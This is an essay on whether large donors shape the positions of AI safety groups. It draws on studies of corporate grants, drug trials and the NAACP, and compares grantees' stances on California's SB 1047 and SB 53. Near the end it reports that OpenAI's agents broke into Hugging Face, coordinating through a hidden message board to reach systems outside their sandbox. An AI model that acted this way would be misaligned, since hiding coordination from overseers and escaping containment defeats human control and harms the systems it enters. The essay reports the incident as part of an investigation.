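Reporters also cover AI risk without this money. Muehlhauser's colleague had listed two writers from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, as grantees who criticised AI companies. Habryka questioned this, and Muehlhauser confirmed that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect. Even the funder's own staff mistook these journalists for grantees, so an outsider who reads only their articles has little chance of telling who paid for them.

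### Which safeguards help

Four common safeguards could reduce a funder's power over its grantees. The next table gives a rough judgement of how well each works against each channel.

| Safeguard | Choice of grantees | Conditions | Anticipation | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several funders | Helps if their tastes differ | Helps, because the grantee can refuse | Helps if no single loss would be fatal | Helps if they care about different questions |
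| Long unrestricted grants | No help to rejected groups | Strong protection | Helps until renewal is near | Little help |
| A limit on one funder's share | No help to rejected groups | Makes refusal affordable | Reduces the fear of losing money | Little help |
| Disclosure | Exposes patterns if it includes refusals | Exposes written demands | Little help | Lets readers allow for the funder's interests |

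Having several funders protects a field only if each decides independently. PauseAI US survived without Open Philanthropy because other donors judged it differently. The Center for AI Policy did less well, and if its defender is right, several funders gave too much weight to the same piece of information. New donors can also disappear. Moskovitz wrote that he had felt "plurality was happening" when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX began funding the field, but FTX collapsed in 2022 and its funding ended.

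A large donor can create a new funder by giving an independent organisation a lump sum to distribute as it likes. Moskovitz once proposed this, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible for every grant. He had reason to believe them. In 2019 he and Tuna had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco, and many people there blamed the couple for Boudin, though Moskovitz hadn't voted for him. Habryka agreed that an independent fund would not protect the couple's reputation, but he thought it would still have given the field a funder with its own judgement. A donor who worries more about blame is less likely to give up control of his money, even though his grantees then have a greater need for an independent funder.

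Habryka has since kept working on the problem. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Chen describes Habryka's plans for a better version of the S-Process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to combine several people's judgements about where money should go. The new version would make any one adviser's dislikes matter less, though a donor can still decide whose advice to ask for.

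Long unrestricted grants protect grantees well from funders' conditions because the grantee has the money and can spend it on anything within its charitable purposes. A group with three years of funding can publish a report its funder dislikes in the first year and hope the funder has forgiven it by the third. As the last year approaches, the group has to think about renewal, and its staff may become more careful about what they say.

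A grantee can more easily survive losing a funder if it limits that funder's share of its budget. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures pay at most 20% of GiveWell's operating costs, so GiveWell could keep operating without them. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, but that policy doesn't limit how much of its funding can come from a single philanthropist.

Tax law only weakly encourages charities to find more donors. An organisation usually needs to get about a third of its support from the public to remain a public charity, and a gift from any one person or private foundation counts towards that third only up to 2% of the organisation's total support. But gifts from other public charities generally count in full. Donor-advised funds belong to public charities, so Moskovitz and Tuna can supply most of a group's money through such a fund without endangering its status.

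But a 50% limit of this kind would have forced Resolution, which has only one funder, to start smaller or wait for a second. Berger has called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. Habryka estimated in 2024 that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, a figure Muehlhauser disputed. In 2025 other donors provided roughly a fifth of the money Open Philanthropy directed, so its dependence on Good Ventures is probably falling.

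Disclosure informs readers more than it changes what funders do. A reader can learn from a public list of grants that Coefficient Giving funds Transformer, but not which stories its reporters decided not to cover. A list of the groups a funder turned down, with reasons, would do more to settle disputes like Elmore's, but it could also hurt those groups, because other donors might treat a refusal as a warning.

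## How researchers separate influence from coincidence

A list of Coefficient Giving's grants can't show what its grantees would have said without the money. Nobody can observe that, so researchers look at indirect evidence, such as what similar groups without the money said, what the same group said in other years, or letters written while the group was deciding its position.

### Why agreement proves little

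Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder supports 100 groups and 90 of them back a bill it likes, while 85 out of 100 comparable groups without its money also back the bill. If the two sets are comparable, about 85 of the funded groups would have backed the bill anyway. The money then explains about five of the 90 supporters, as long as it didn't turn any group against the bill. So if a funded group backs the bill, there is only about a 6% chance that the money is the reason.

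If only 30 of the 100 unfunded groups backed the bill, the money could explain the support of 60 of the 90 funded groups that backed it. A critic who looks only at the funded groups would find 90% support in either case and couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Small samples make it harder to separate influence from coincidence. With 20 groups on each side, the difference between 90% and 85% is one group (18 versus 17), so a single director changing her mind could remove it.

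### Company foundations and American regulations

The closest study to the question about AI safety groups is *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), which examined whether large companies' grants to nonprofits are connected with the comments those nonprofits submit on proposed regulations. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, then accept and consider public comments before making it final. A regulator expects a company to defend its own profits, but may be more persuaded if a charity agrees with it.

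The researchers started with 1,397 companies that had been in the Fortune 500 or S&P 500, two lists of large American companies, between 1995 and 2016. Of these, 532 had charitable foundations, whose tax returns list their grants. They matched the grants to comments that organisations posted on a government website from 2003 to 2016. The companies posted 16,008 comments, and 11,002 nonprofits that had received at least one of the grants posted another 52,488.

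The researchers first measured how often a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule in the same year. This happened in 0.175% of possible combinations of company, nonprofit and year. In the simplest comparison, a grant in that year or the year before was associated with an increase of 1.167 percentage points in this rate, more than six times the average.

Drug companies tend to give to health charities, and both tend to comment on health rules, with or without a grant. Bertrand and colleagues therefore tracked each pair of company and nonprofit over time, to see whether the two commented on the same rules more often just after a grant than in other years. The increase shrank to 0.133 points, or 76% of the average rate, and to 46% when they also allowed for years in which either organisation was unusually active.

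Nearly nine-tenths of the original link therefore disappeared once the researchers controlled for whatever was constant about each pair. Much of that was probably selection or common cause. But this method also removes any influence that stays constant. If a nonprofit gets a grant every year and supports its donor every year, the comparison can't detect an effect because nothing changes. This would be a serious problem in studying an AI safety group that has had the same main funder since it opened.

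The researchers also compared grants made just before a comment with grants made just after it. In their strictest comparison, only the earlier grants predicted the comment. If shared interests explained everything, the later grants should have predicted it about as well.

They then measured whether the comments used similar language. Their software turned each comment into a list of numbers, called a vector, that summarised the words in it and gave more weight to words that few other comments used. If two comments have vectors *a* and *b*, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

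cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

After a recent grant, a nonprofit's comment was closer to the company's by 4.7% of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The figure was 6.1% when the researchers compared each pair with itself. Both shifts are too small to notice by reading two letters side by side. The 6.1% figure is also statistically weak. It passes only the 10% threshold, meaning a result this strong could turn up as often as one time in ten if grants made no difference, and researchers usually want no more than one in twenty.

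Two comments can use the same words to say opposite things, so Bertrand and colleagues scored how negative each comment was. They found no link between grants and how closely the scores matched, and concluded that donors were not systematically funding opponents who shared their vocabulary. But they also found no sign that grantees moved towards their donors' attitude to a rule. The scores may have been too crude to detect such a change, because they were based on counting negative words from a list designed for financial reports.

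The regulators' responses suggest that grantees' comments were useful to the companies. When one of a company's recent grantees had also commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's comment by about 16% of a standard deviation. Agencies that usually name commenters were also more than twice as likely to mention the company in these cases. Accounting for the company's spending on lobbying the agency did not change these results.

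Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for these patterns. Nonprofits may change their comments in return for money (influence), or companies may seek out and fund nonprofits that already agree with them about a new rule (selection). Comparing the same company and nonprofit over time rules out long-standing agreement as the explanation, but not agreement that arose just before the grant. The researchers doubt that companies can usually target their grants so precisely, though they accept that it's possible. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, states more confidently that companies use grants "to induce" favourable comments.

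Even if a company only funds charities that already agree with it, the grants can mislead a regulator who doesn't know about them. She may count the company's and the charity's comments as two independent opinions, when the charity might not have commented without the company's money.

We shouldn't assume that most corporate giving works like this. A related study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020), estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. Both studies concern foundations attached to companies, so we can infer little about Good Ventures' grantees from these percentages. Comparing a group with itself before and after a grant would still work.

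### What drug trials add

Medicine has much more evidence on funders, because many teams test similar products and report measurable results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews this evidence for Cochrane, which publishes summaries of medical research. The review covers 75 papers, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*. The papers compare manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

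Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded studies to find that the product worked (uncertainty range 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to find the same.

Selection could explain some of this gap. A company that has already tested a drug in the laboratory may pay for large trials only if it expects the drug to work. But Lundh and colleagues also compared each study's conclusions with its own results. The two agreed only 0.83 times as often in industry-sponsored studies as in others. Choosing more promising drugs to test wouldn't explain that difference. This finding is less certain than the other, because it rests on six papers and its margin of uncertainty runs from 0.70 to 0.98, close to 1, which would mean no difference.

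The standard checks for bias in medical studies did not explain why sponsored studies had more favorable results. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can affect a study, including the choice of question, the design, the analysis and which results get published. For example, a company could test its drug against too low a dose of a competitor's and then report the result accurately.

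The review gives a better measure of how often sponsored studies favour the product than of how much they exaggerate. The reviewers could not combine another 19 papers on the size of the reported benefits because the data were presented too differently, and the results of those papers varied.

AI policy has no equivalent of a drug trial, because researchers can't randomly assign a licensing law to some countries and not others. They could still borrow the method of comparing a trial's results with its conclusions. They could collect think-tank papers on one bill, hide the funders' names, and ask readers whether each paper's recommendations follow from its analysis. If the recommendations went beyond the analysis more often in funded papers, and always in the funder's direction, existing agreement between funder and think tank would be a poor explanation for the pattern.

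### The NAACP and the Garland Fund

Historians can sometimes read what a funder and a grantee wrote to each other while negotiating. Francis did this in *The Price of Civil Rights* for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and its biggest early funder, the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. Charles Garland, who provided the money in 1922, told the fund's board not to use grants to control anyone's policy.

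At the time, the NAACP was mainly concerned with lynching and mob violence against Black Americans. The Garland Fund's first grants to it, in 1922 and 1923, came to $3,365.50 and helped publicise an anti-lynching bill in Congress. But by the mid-1930s, the NAACP was concentrating its legal work on segregated schools.

Francis dated the change by reading the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940 and counting how often the board discussed racial violence, education, labour and voting. Racial violence was the most discussed of these topics every year until 1931, and then education overtook it. The count can't explain the change by itself, because once the NAACP had money for school lawsuits, its board naturally had them to discuss.

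The letters and memos are more informative. In 1924 James Weldon Johnson, an NAACP leader and the fund's only Black director, gave the fund five recommendations, with the campaign against lynching first and a fairer share of school money last. In 1929 the fund stopped accepting applications and began designing its own projects. In March 1930 its treasurer, Morris Ernst, complained that Walter White of the NAACP was taking too long over a proposal. Johnson warned White that Ernst might want something he hadn't yet spelled out. White then asked Ernst to be specific and promised, "I will give you what you want." He sent a draft two weeks later, saying he had "no pride of authorship".

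The fund's board approved the final plan by six votes to five. It offered the NAACP $100,000 for lawsuits over schools, segregated railway cars, juries and housing, but not lynching.

A list of grants would have shown a generous funder supporting the same civil rights group for years, which looks like selection. The proposal would have been even more misleading, because historians took a memo by White as evidence that the NAACP itself wanted to focus on education. Only the correspondence shows that Ernst had told White what to put in the memo.

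The Garland Fund's preferences explain why lynching dropped out of the plan better than they explain why the NAACP chose schools over transport. The Depression destroyed much of the fund's wealth, and its board approved only $10,000, with the possibility of another $10,000 later. Charles Hamilton Houston, the NAACP's own lawyer, then recommended concentrating on schools because $10,000 couldn't support national campaigns on both.

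Other scholars have argued that the NAACP changed direction strategically, to survive when money was scarce. Francis accepts this in part but thinks it ignores how little bargaining power a poor Black organisation had against a wealthy white funder. Both accounts describe influence as defined here, because in both the NAACP took on a programme it would not have chosen without the prospect of money, though they disagree about how willingly it did so.

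Nobody at the Garland Fund stood to make money from school lawsuits, so a funder can redirect a movement without a financial interest in the result. The result isn't always bad. The school campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools, which Francis thinks would not have happened without the grant. She also thinks the grant left the campaign against racial violence with far fewer resources.

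### Forest certification

The grants to the NAACP changed one organisation's programme. Foundations can also help to create a field of new organisations. The sociologist Tim Bartley has studied certification, in which a private body checks a company's products against a standard and lets the company advertise that they meet it. Shoppers who want wood from well-managed forests, for example, can look for a certification label.

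*Certifying Forests and Factories* (Bartley, 2003) compares how certification systems arose for wood products and for clothing factories, paying attention to "roads not taken", the options that people considered early on and dropped. It traces certification to campaigns against companies and to a neoliberal political setting that favoured markets over government rules. Bartley's 2007 article, *How Foundations Shape Social Movements*, examines the part foundations played in building a field of organisations around forest certification.

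Comparing two industries helps separate a funder's effect from wider causes. If certification had appeared only in the industry where foundations paid for it, the money would look essential. If it also appeared in an industry with little foundation money, the political setting would be a better explanation, though foundations could still have affected which version succeeded.

The abandoned options matter because a list of grants includes only funded projects. A historian of AI safety would want to know what the movement's founders were considering before large donors arrived, and which of those plans they dropped for lack of money. Counting the opinions of today's groups would miss the groups that never opened.

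### Five tests

These studies suggest five tests to apply to a funded group. The table shows which results would count strongly against each explanation, though no single result is proof.

| Test | Against influence | Against selection | Against common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions before the first grant | The group already held the position and had no hope of the money | The group held a different position | Cannot rule it out |
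| Change after money starts or stops | The position survives after all hope of money has gone | The position changes soon after the money starts | The change follows the money, with no other event to explain it |
| Matched unfunded groups | Both sets change equally | Both sets agreed with the funder equally often before the grants | Groups with the same ideas and friends differ according to funding |
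| Issues where the funder's financial interest and stated beliefs diverge | Groups follow the beliefs, which rules out only influence that serves the financial interest | The same result rules out only selection that serves the financial interest | Groups follow the financial interest, so shared beliefs explain little |
| Internal documents | The group reached its decision before the funder's wishes could affect it | The funder chose the group despite disagreeing with it | One side took its position from the other |

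**Positions before the first grant** are often easy to check, because public statements have dates. Bertrand and colleagues describe a Cleveland church whose leader had raised concerns about an electricity company's plan and whose members had marched against it. In 2016 the company's foundation gave the church $100,000, and the church's leader was the main signatory of a letter supporting the plan. The company hadn't picked a church that already agreed with it. But the leader could still have changed his mind for another reason, and a group that hopes for money may change its position before any arrives. An organisation that started with the funder's money has no earlier record, so a researcher has to look at what its founders wrote before they opened it.

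**A change after money starts or stops** is more convincing evidence of influence if nothing else happened at the same time. The charity Save the Children stopped campaigning for taxes on sugary drinks in 2010, after Coca-Cola and PepsiCo had given it more than $5 million in 2009. In AI policy, other events often coincide with changes in funding. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 changed many people's minds about AI, so an advocate who received a grant around then and became more alarmed may have been reacting to ChatGPT rather than to the grant.

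The order of events also matters when funding stops. A coal company cut off the NAACP's St Louis branch after the branch criticised coal to a federal agency, and explained, "We only give money to our friends". This is selection, because the criticism came before the cut, although other branches that heard about it may have become more careful.

**Matched unfunded groups** show what might have happened without the money, but only if we know how many groups in each set backed the bill beforehand. In the invented example, 90% of funded groups and 85% of unfunded groups backed the bill. If 60% and 55% backed it before the grants, support rose by 30 points in both sets. The money then had no visible effect, and the five-point gap already existed, probably because of selection. If the earlier figures were 40% and 55%, support rose by 50 points among funded groups and 30 among unfunded ones, so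 the money could account for 20 points of the increase.

This calculation assumes that both sets would have changed equally without the grants. Groups that narrowly missed a grant are probably the best comparison, because the funder took them seriously. But outsiders rarely know which groups those were, and a rejected group may still try to please the funder in the hope of getting a grant next time.

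**Issues on which the funder's financial interest and stated beliefs conflict** are the most useful for judging the accusation against Moskovitz. He says AI is moving too fast, but a long pause would probably reduce the value of the Anthropic shares he gave to a nonprofit. If groups that he and Tuna fund campaign for a pause, the shares are a poor explanation for their position, though his beliefs may still have affected it. If they oppose a pause, the shares are a possible explanation, but the groups may just think a pause is unworkable. This test can't separate influence from selection, because a funder can serve its interest or its beliefs by choosing groups that already agree with it, as well as by changing what groups say. A researcher should write down which position would benefit the funder before looking at what the groups said.

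**Internal documents** can show who wanted what, and when. In Ohio, several nonprofits submitted testimony supporting a bailout for a utility that had funded them, and metadata in the files showed that the utility's lobbyist had created the documents. In a 1994 budget, the Mobil oil company's foundation gave a reason for most grants under the heading "Benefits to Mobil". Neither the lobbyist's role nor the foundation's reasons would have appeared in a tax return. The Ohio files are good evidence of influence, whereas the Mobil budget mainly shows why the company chose its grantees.

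The documents that become public are probably not typical, since lawsuits and leaks tend to follow bad behaviour. They may also come from only one side. Francis read the NAACP's papers alongside the Garland Fund's because their accounts of the same grant differed. Even complete files may not record criticism that grantees withheld without being asked to.

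## Whether funded groups' positions follow the funder's interests

AI safety groups' correspondence with their funders is mostly private, so nobody can yet study it as Francis studied the NAACP's. The groups' public positions on legislation are easier to compare. Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic, so the most useful positions are those on bills that Anthropic wanted to weaken.

### Eight groups and two Californian bills

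SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of, for example, mass casualties from a chemical weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, later introduced SB 53, which mainly requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

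Legislative staff in California list the groups for and against each bill. The next table combines two of these lists, from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (June 2024) and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (September 2025). "Not listed" means only that a group is missing from the list. Two of the funding entries come from *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), which reported that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety and had given $2.7 million for AI governance work to Rethink Priorities, which was funding the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The last column covers a pause in AI development, New York's RAISE Act, and federal pre-emption, meaning a national law or order that overrides state AI laws.

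| Organisation | Money from Moskovitz and Tuna | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Pause, RAISE Act or pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | $36.6 million in 2025, over $70 million more promised | Supported | Supported | Unclear |
| MATS | $250,000 in 2019 for the project that became MATS | Supported | Not listed | Unclear |
| Center for AI Safety | Yes, by 2023 | Co-sponsored, through its Action Fund | Not listed | Unclear |
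| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Yes, through Rethink Priorities | Not listed | Not listed | Unclear |
| Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million in 2015, but most of its wealth came from Buterin | Not listed | Supported | Organised the 2023 pause letter |
| Encode | No documented grant | Co-sponsored | Co-sponsored | Unclear |
| Center for AI Policy | No documented grant | Not listed | Supported | Unclear |
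| PauseAI US | Turned down | Not listed | Not listed | Campaigns for a pause |
| Anthropic | Moskovitz invested | Wanted it weakened | Supported | Criticised RAISE, prefers federal rules |
| OpenAI | $30 million in 2017 | Opposed | Denied opposing it, but lobbied against it | Lobbied against state safety rules |

Redwood, MATS and the Center for AI Safety had all received money from Open Philanthropy, and all three backed SB 1047, the stricter of the two bills. This counts against the idea that the money protects AI companies from binding rules. Encode, which has no documented grant, co-sponsored both bills, so a group evidently didn't need the money to take this position.

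We can infer much less from a group's absence from a list. The June 2024 list dates from two months before the final vote, and some groups may have written in later. The law also limits lobbying by charities, which is one reason for the Center for AI Safety to have a separate Action Fund. A think tank like the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy might stay off such lists regardless of who funded it.

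Listed support can also be misleading. The legislature amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, four days before staff verified the Senate's list. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *SB 53* (2025) that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Some of the groups in the table may therefore have endorsed a stronger bill than the one that passed.

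SB 53 also had supporters well outside the AI safety movement, including labour unions, the University of California and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had asked for changes to SB 1047 but backed SB 53. Groups with such different concerns could support the bill without sharing a donor.

### What Anthropic asked for

In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told California legislators that it did not support SB 1047 as written. It objected mainly that the state could sue a developer for large penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best, so officials might enforce useless or harmful ones. It wanted each company to write and publish its own safety plan. Under its proposal, the state would punish companies that lied about their plans, and a company with a poor plan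 would share the liability if a catastrophe followed.

The legislature made some of these changes. In August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's proposal, and that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although the company wasn't certain. Anthropic had headed its July letter "Support if amended", but the August heading gave only the bill's number and author. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) counted the company among the bill's supporters, while some safety advocates thought the letter fell short of support.

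These advocates also found it hard to reconcile Anthropic's objections with its forecast, in the August letter, that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away. If catastrophe is that close, waiting for harm before enforcing standards looks reckless. Anthropic would reply that the field was changing too quickly for fixed rules, and that burdensome ones might discredit the idea of regulating catastrophic risk.

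The next table compares the two bills with what Anthropic asked for between them.

| Provision | SB 1047 in June 2024 | Anthropic's proposal, July 2024 | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must give reasonable assurance against unreasonable risks | Company decides the content | Company decides the content, on set topics |
| Dangerous models | Developer may not release them | State acts early only if catastrophe is imminent | No ban on release |
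| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | None | None |
| Outside audits | Compulsory from 2028 | Not part of the proposal | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 53 is much closer to Anthropic's proposal than to SB 1047. It is milder than the proposal in one respect, because it omits the shared liability Anthropic suggested. A critic could reasonably say that after two years of advocacy, California got the kind of law Anthropic wanted, and that groups funded with Moskovitz's money supported it.

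But the bill's history is a simpler explanation than the donor's money. Newsom had vetoed the stricter bill, and the working group he then appointed recommended more transparency from developers. The legislature later dropped SB 53's plan for independent audits from 2030 and reduced its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, less than 0.001% of Anthropic's value that month. The Assembly committee attributed these cuts to "opposition concerns". Any group that wanted a law, regardless of who funded the group, had to choose between this bill and another veto.

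The order of events also suggests that Anthropic didn't lead the campaign. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic (2025) announced its endorsement on 8 September, three days after the last amendments.

SB 1047 is the better test of financial influence, because Moskovitz still owned his Anthropic shares when the legislature debated it. The Center for AI Safety, which he helped fund, sponsored the bill, while Anthropic wanted to weaken it. The center was also willing to compromise, since it still supported the bill after the August amendments. It is less clear how much the bill could have affected the value of his shares. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill would probably be a manageable burden, so a shareholder who thought only about money might not have cared whether it passed.

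### Who would have carried the burden

David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety laws to burden its smaller competitors. If the funded groups were helping with that, they would likely have opposed exemptions for small companies, but sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53 promoted those bills' exemptions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that SB 1047 would help level the playing field for academics and start-ups. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, wrote that the bill would not burden smaller companies. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million in an earlier draft.

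Anthropic wanted small companies left out too. In its July letter, the company accepted a threshold of $100 million in training costs and asked for the power to raise it.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that SB 1047 would entrench the biggest companies. The bill was more lenient toward models built on top of an existing large model than toward models built from scratch, so a start-up might find it easier to adapt a big company's model than to train a rival one. This is a serious objection to the bill's design, but OpenAI opposed the bill even though it would have been one of the companies that gained.

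The Secure AI Project also told legislators that SB 53's requirements for large companies were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Someone who suspects that the money protects AI companies could cite this as an admission that the law changes very little. But sponsors who need votes have an obvious reason to make a bill sound undemanding, and the law at least makes it harder for a company to quietly abandon a voluntary promise.

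### New York and Washington

New York's RAISE Act gave Anthropic another chance to support stricter rules. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and barred them from releasing models that risked mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, according to Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025). Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who called some of the bill's key definitions "overly broad/unclear" and worried about its effect on smaller developers. But the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power, according to AllMind's *Here's what's in the RAISE Act, a state-level AI bill*.

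Clark's comments angered some safety advocates. In one online discussion, a critic accused Anthropic of misrepresenting the bill and told employees to stop making its models more capable. Another commenter defended the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, noting that financial companies already meet it for cyberattacks. Anthropic had called that kind of deadline too short in California. The critics' funding is unknown, so their anger shows only that people in the movement were willing to attack Anthropic.

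Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that supporters feared industry pressure on Governor Kathy Hochul would get the bill's ban on releasing dangerous models removed. Transformer, a Coefficient Giving grantee, drew attention to the provision that an AI company's shareholders had most reason to dislike. New York then enacted a version that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as harmonising directly with SB 53. We would learn a lot from knowing which of the eight groups fought to keep the ban, but their positions on RAISE are much harder to establish than their positions in California.

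The same problem affects the comparison on pre-emption. In December 2025, Gounardes and Bores wrote in *Trump's Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway* that President Trump's plan for an executive order against state AI rules proved "Big Tech billionaires" were in charge. Critics say the same about AI safety advocacy. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had sponsored state bills, so they had reason to oppose an order that could make such laws worthless.

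The Anthropic shares don't give their owner a clear financial interest in either side of the argument about pre-emption. Anthropic says federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, but it endorsed SB 53 because it didn't expect Washington to act in time. A single national law would spare the company the cost of complying with 50 different ones, while a ban on state rules with nothing to replace them would leave it with less regulation than it says it wants.

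In his interview with Stratechery, Moskovitz answered complaints about a patchwork of conflicting state laws by asking, "Can we have one first?" California already had one, SB 53, which had become law 11 days earlier. He also thought that most of Open Philanthropy's policy efforts had "gotten nowhere", although he said it had been involved in restricting exports of advanced chips.

### A pause, and what the funders believe

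The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI US are the two groups in the table known for demanding a pause, and neither depends on Moskovitz and Tuna. Given the Anthropic shares, this is the result that best fits a financial motive. But PauseAI US has said it receives money from the Future of Life Institute, so the two are not fully independent examples.

Moskovitz's stated beliefs could also lead him to prefer research groups to pause campaigns, even if he held no Anthropic shares. He says AI is moving too fast, but he told Stratechery that people who want a pause are only "a particular subgroup" of effective altruists, and that he had not signed their letter. He contrasted Open Philanthropy's more measured language with the very confident statements of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants a worldwide halt.

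Tuna's views are equally compatible with a cautious portfolio. She told Forbes India that managing the risks requires "coordination across companies and across countries", because competition pushes each developer to move as quickly as possible. Both a pause agreed by every developer and shared safety standards would be forms of coordination. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 could coordinate countries, so the groups that backed them were not just carrying out her programme.

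The movement's fears about AI also don't seem to come from its funders' views. Moskovitz was investing in AI from 2012, around the time he and Tuna began donating in circles close to the effective altruism community. AI risk was a major concern there, but he dismissed it as science fiction. When OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, he still thought such systems would "never scale". By then Open Philanthropy had treated AI as a priority for four years. Moskovitz says he changed his mind after writing down his predictions and finding they were wrong.

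By his own recollection, the donor came to share a worry about the dangers of AI that his advisers and grantees already had. If he wasn't yet worried in 2015, people who feared AI then can't have got that fear from him. His account doesn't cover which laws to pass, and he could still have influenced grantees' views on policy later, especially after he left Asana's top job.

Groups with other sources of money had similar worries. In 2023, when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy began publishing, Matsakis found two more new groups in Washington. Eric Gastfriend told her he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation alone. Daniel Colson's Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had anonymous donors from technology and finance, so outsiders can't rule out that Moskovitz was one of them. Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism group at Harvard, and Colson had helped run a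 project to start such groups at every college. Effective altruism seems to be the common cause of these concerns, since people from the movement reached similar views with money from different places.

Moskovitz objected when an interviewer suggested that funding effective altruists meant funding all of their ideas. He said that Open Philanthropy pays particular organisations to do particular things it thinks are justified, and that effective altruists often disagree with each other about AI. If they do, he and his wife can affect which side grows by choosing whom to fund, without changing anyone's opinion.

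Another test came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A shareholder could welcome the change because it leaves the company freer to keep up with its competitors, while anyone who thinks AI is moving too fast should be disappointed. Transformer covered the new policy and the criticism of Karnofsky. If most other grantees kept quiet, that would be a bad sign for their independence, but one publication's coverage doesn't show whether they did.

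### Investigating OpenAI and criticising Anthropic

Besides supporting bills, Redwood Research has helped investigate OpenAI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two researchers from METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW. They reported in August that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board before reaching systems outside their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. TNW called the investigation the closest thing to an independent audit of a leading AI company's worst incident.

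One of the funder's largest grantees documented OpenAI's failure, which would be surprising if the 2017 grant had left the funder's circle loyal to OpenAI. The investigation is a weaker test of loyalty to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, because bad news about OpenAI might send customers to Anthropic or might frighten governments into restricting both companies. A better test would be to give the same investigators the same access after a comparable accident at Anthropic and see whether they described it as bluntly.

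OpenAI also invited the investigators in and controlled what they could see. In such work, the investigators' wish to be invited back may matter more than a funder's preferences.

Alexander Berger defended the arrangement to Smith. He said of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves", that philanthropy could build up technical expertise before governments were ready to regulate, and that regulators might later hire the people it had trained. His view of oversight is more demanding than Anthropic's in July 2024, when the company wanted to decide the contents of its own safety plan. But if grantees' staff do become regulators, the funder will have helped to choose who is qualified for those jobs, and a list of positions on bills would not show that influence.

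Comparing how often grantees criticise OpenAI and Anthropic would be hard even with a complete list of the grantees' statements. OpenAI tried to end its nonprofit's control over it, and Encode and the Midas Project opposed that. Anthropic was never controlled by a nonprofit, so groups had no reason to run a similar campaign against it. A fair comparison needs an issue on which both companies acted similarly.

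The lobbying on SB 1047 comes close to testing this. OpenAI opposed the bill outright, while Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it qualified approval. Some safety advocates praised Anthropic's August letter as thoughtful and much better than OpenAI's. Others were angrier with Anthropic than with OpenAI because they had expected more from it, and one critic accused it of trying to gut the proposed regulator. Because Anthropic's position was milder than OpenAI's, milder criticism of it would have been justified. Evidence of bias would have to show that grantees criticized Anthropic less than unfunded groups did.

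### When the money came and went

FTX's collapse in November 2022 abruptly ended its founder's donations to AI safety and left Open Philanthropy more dominant than before. Because the collapse had nothing to do with any group's opinions about AI, it is in principle a good test of whether funding shapes those opinions. If grantees try to please the funder they need most, groups that lost FTX's money should then have moved closer to Open Philanthropy's views, and groups that never had any should not have moved.

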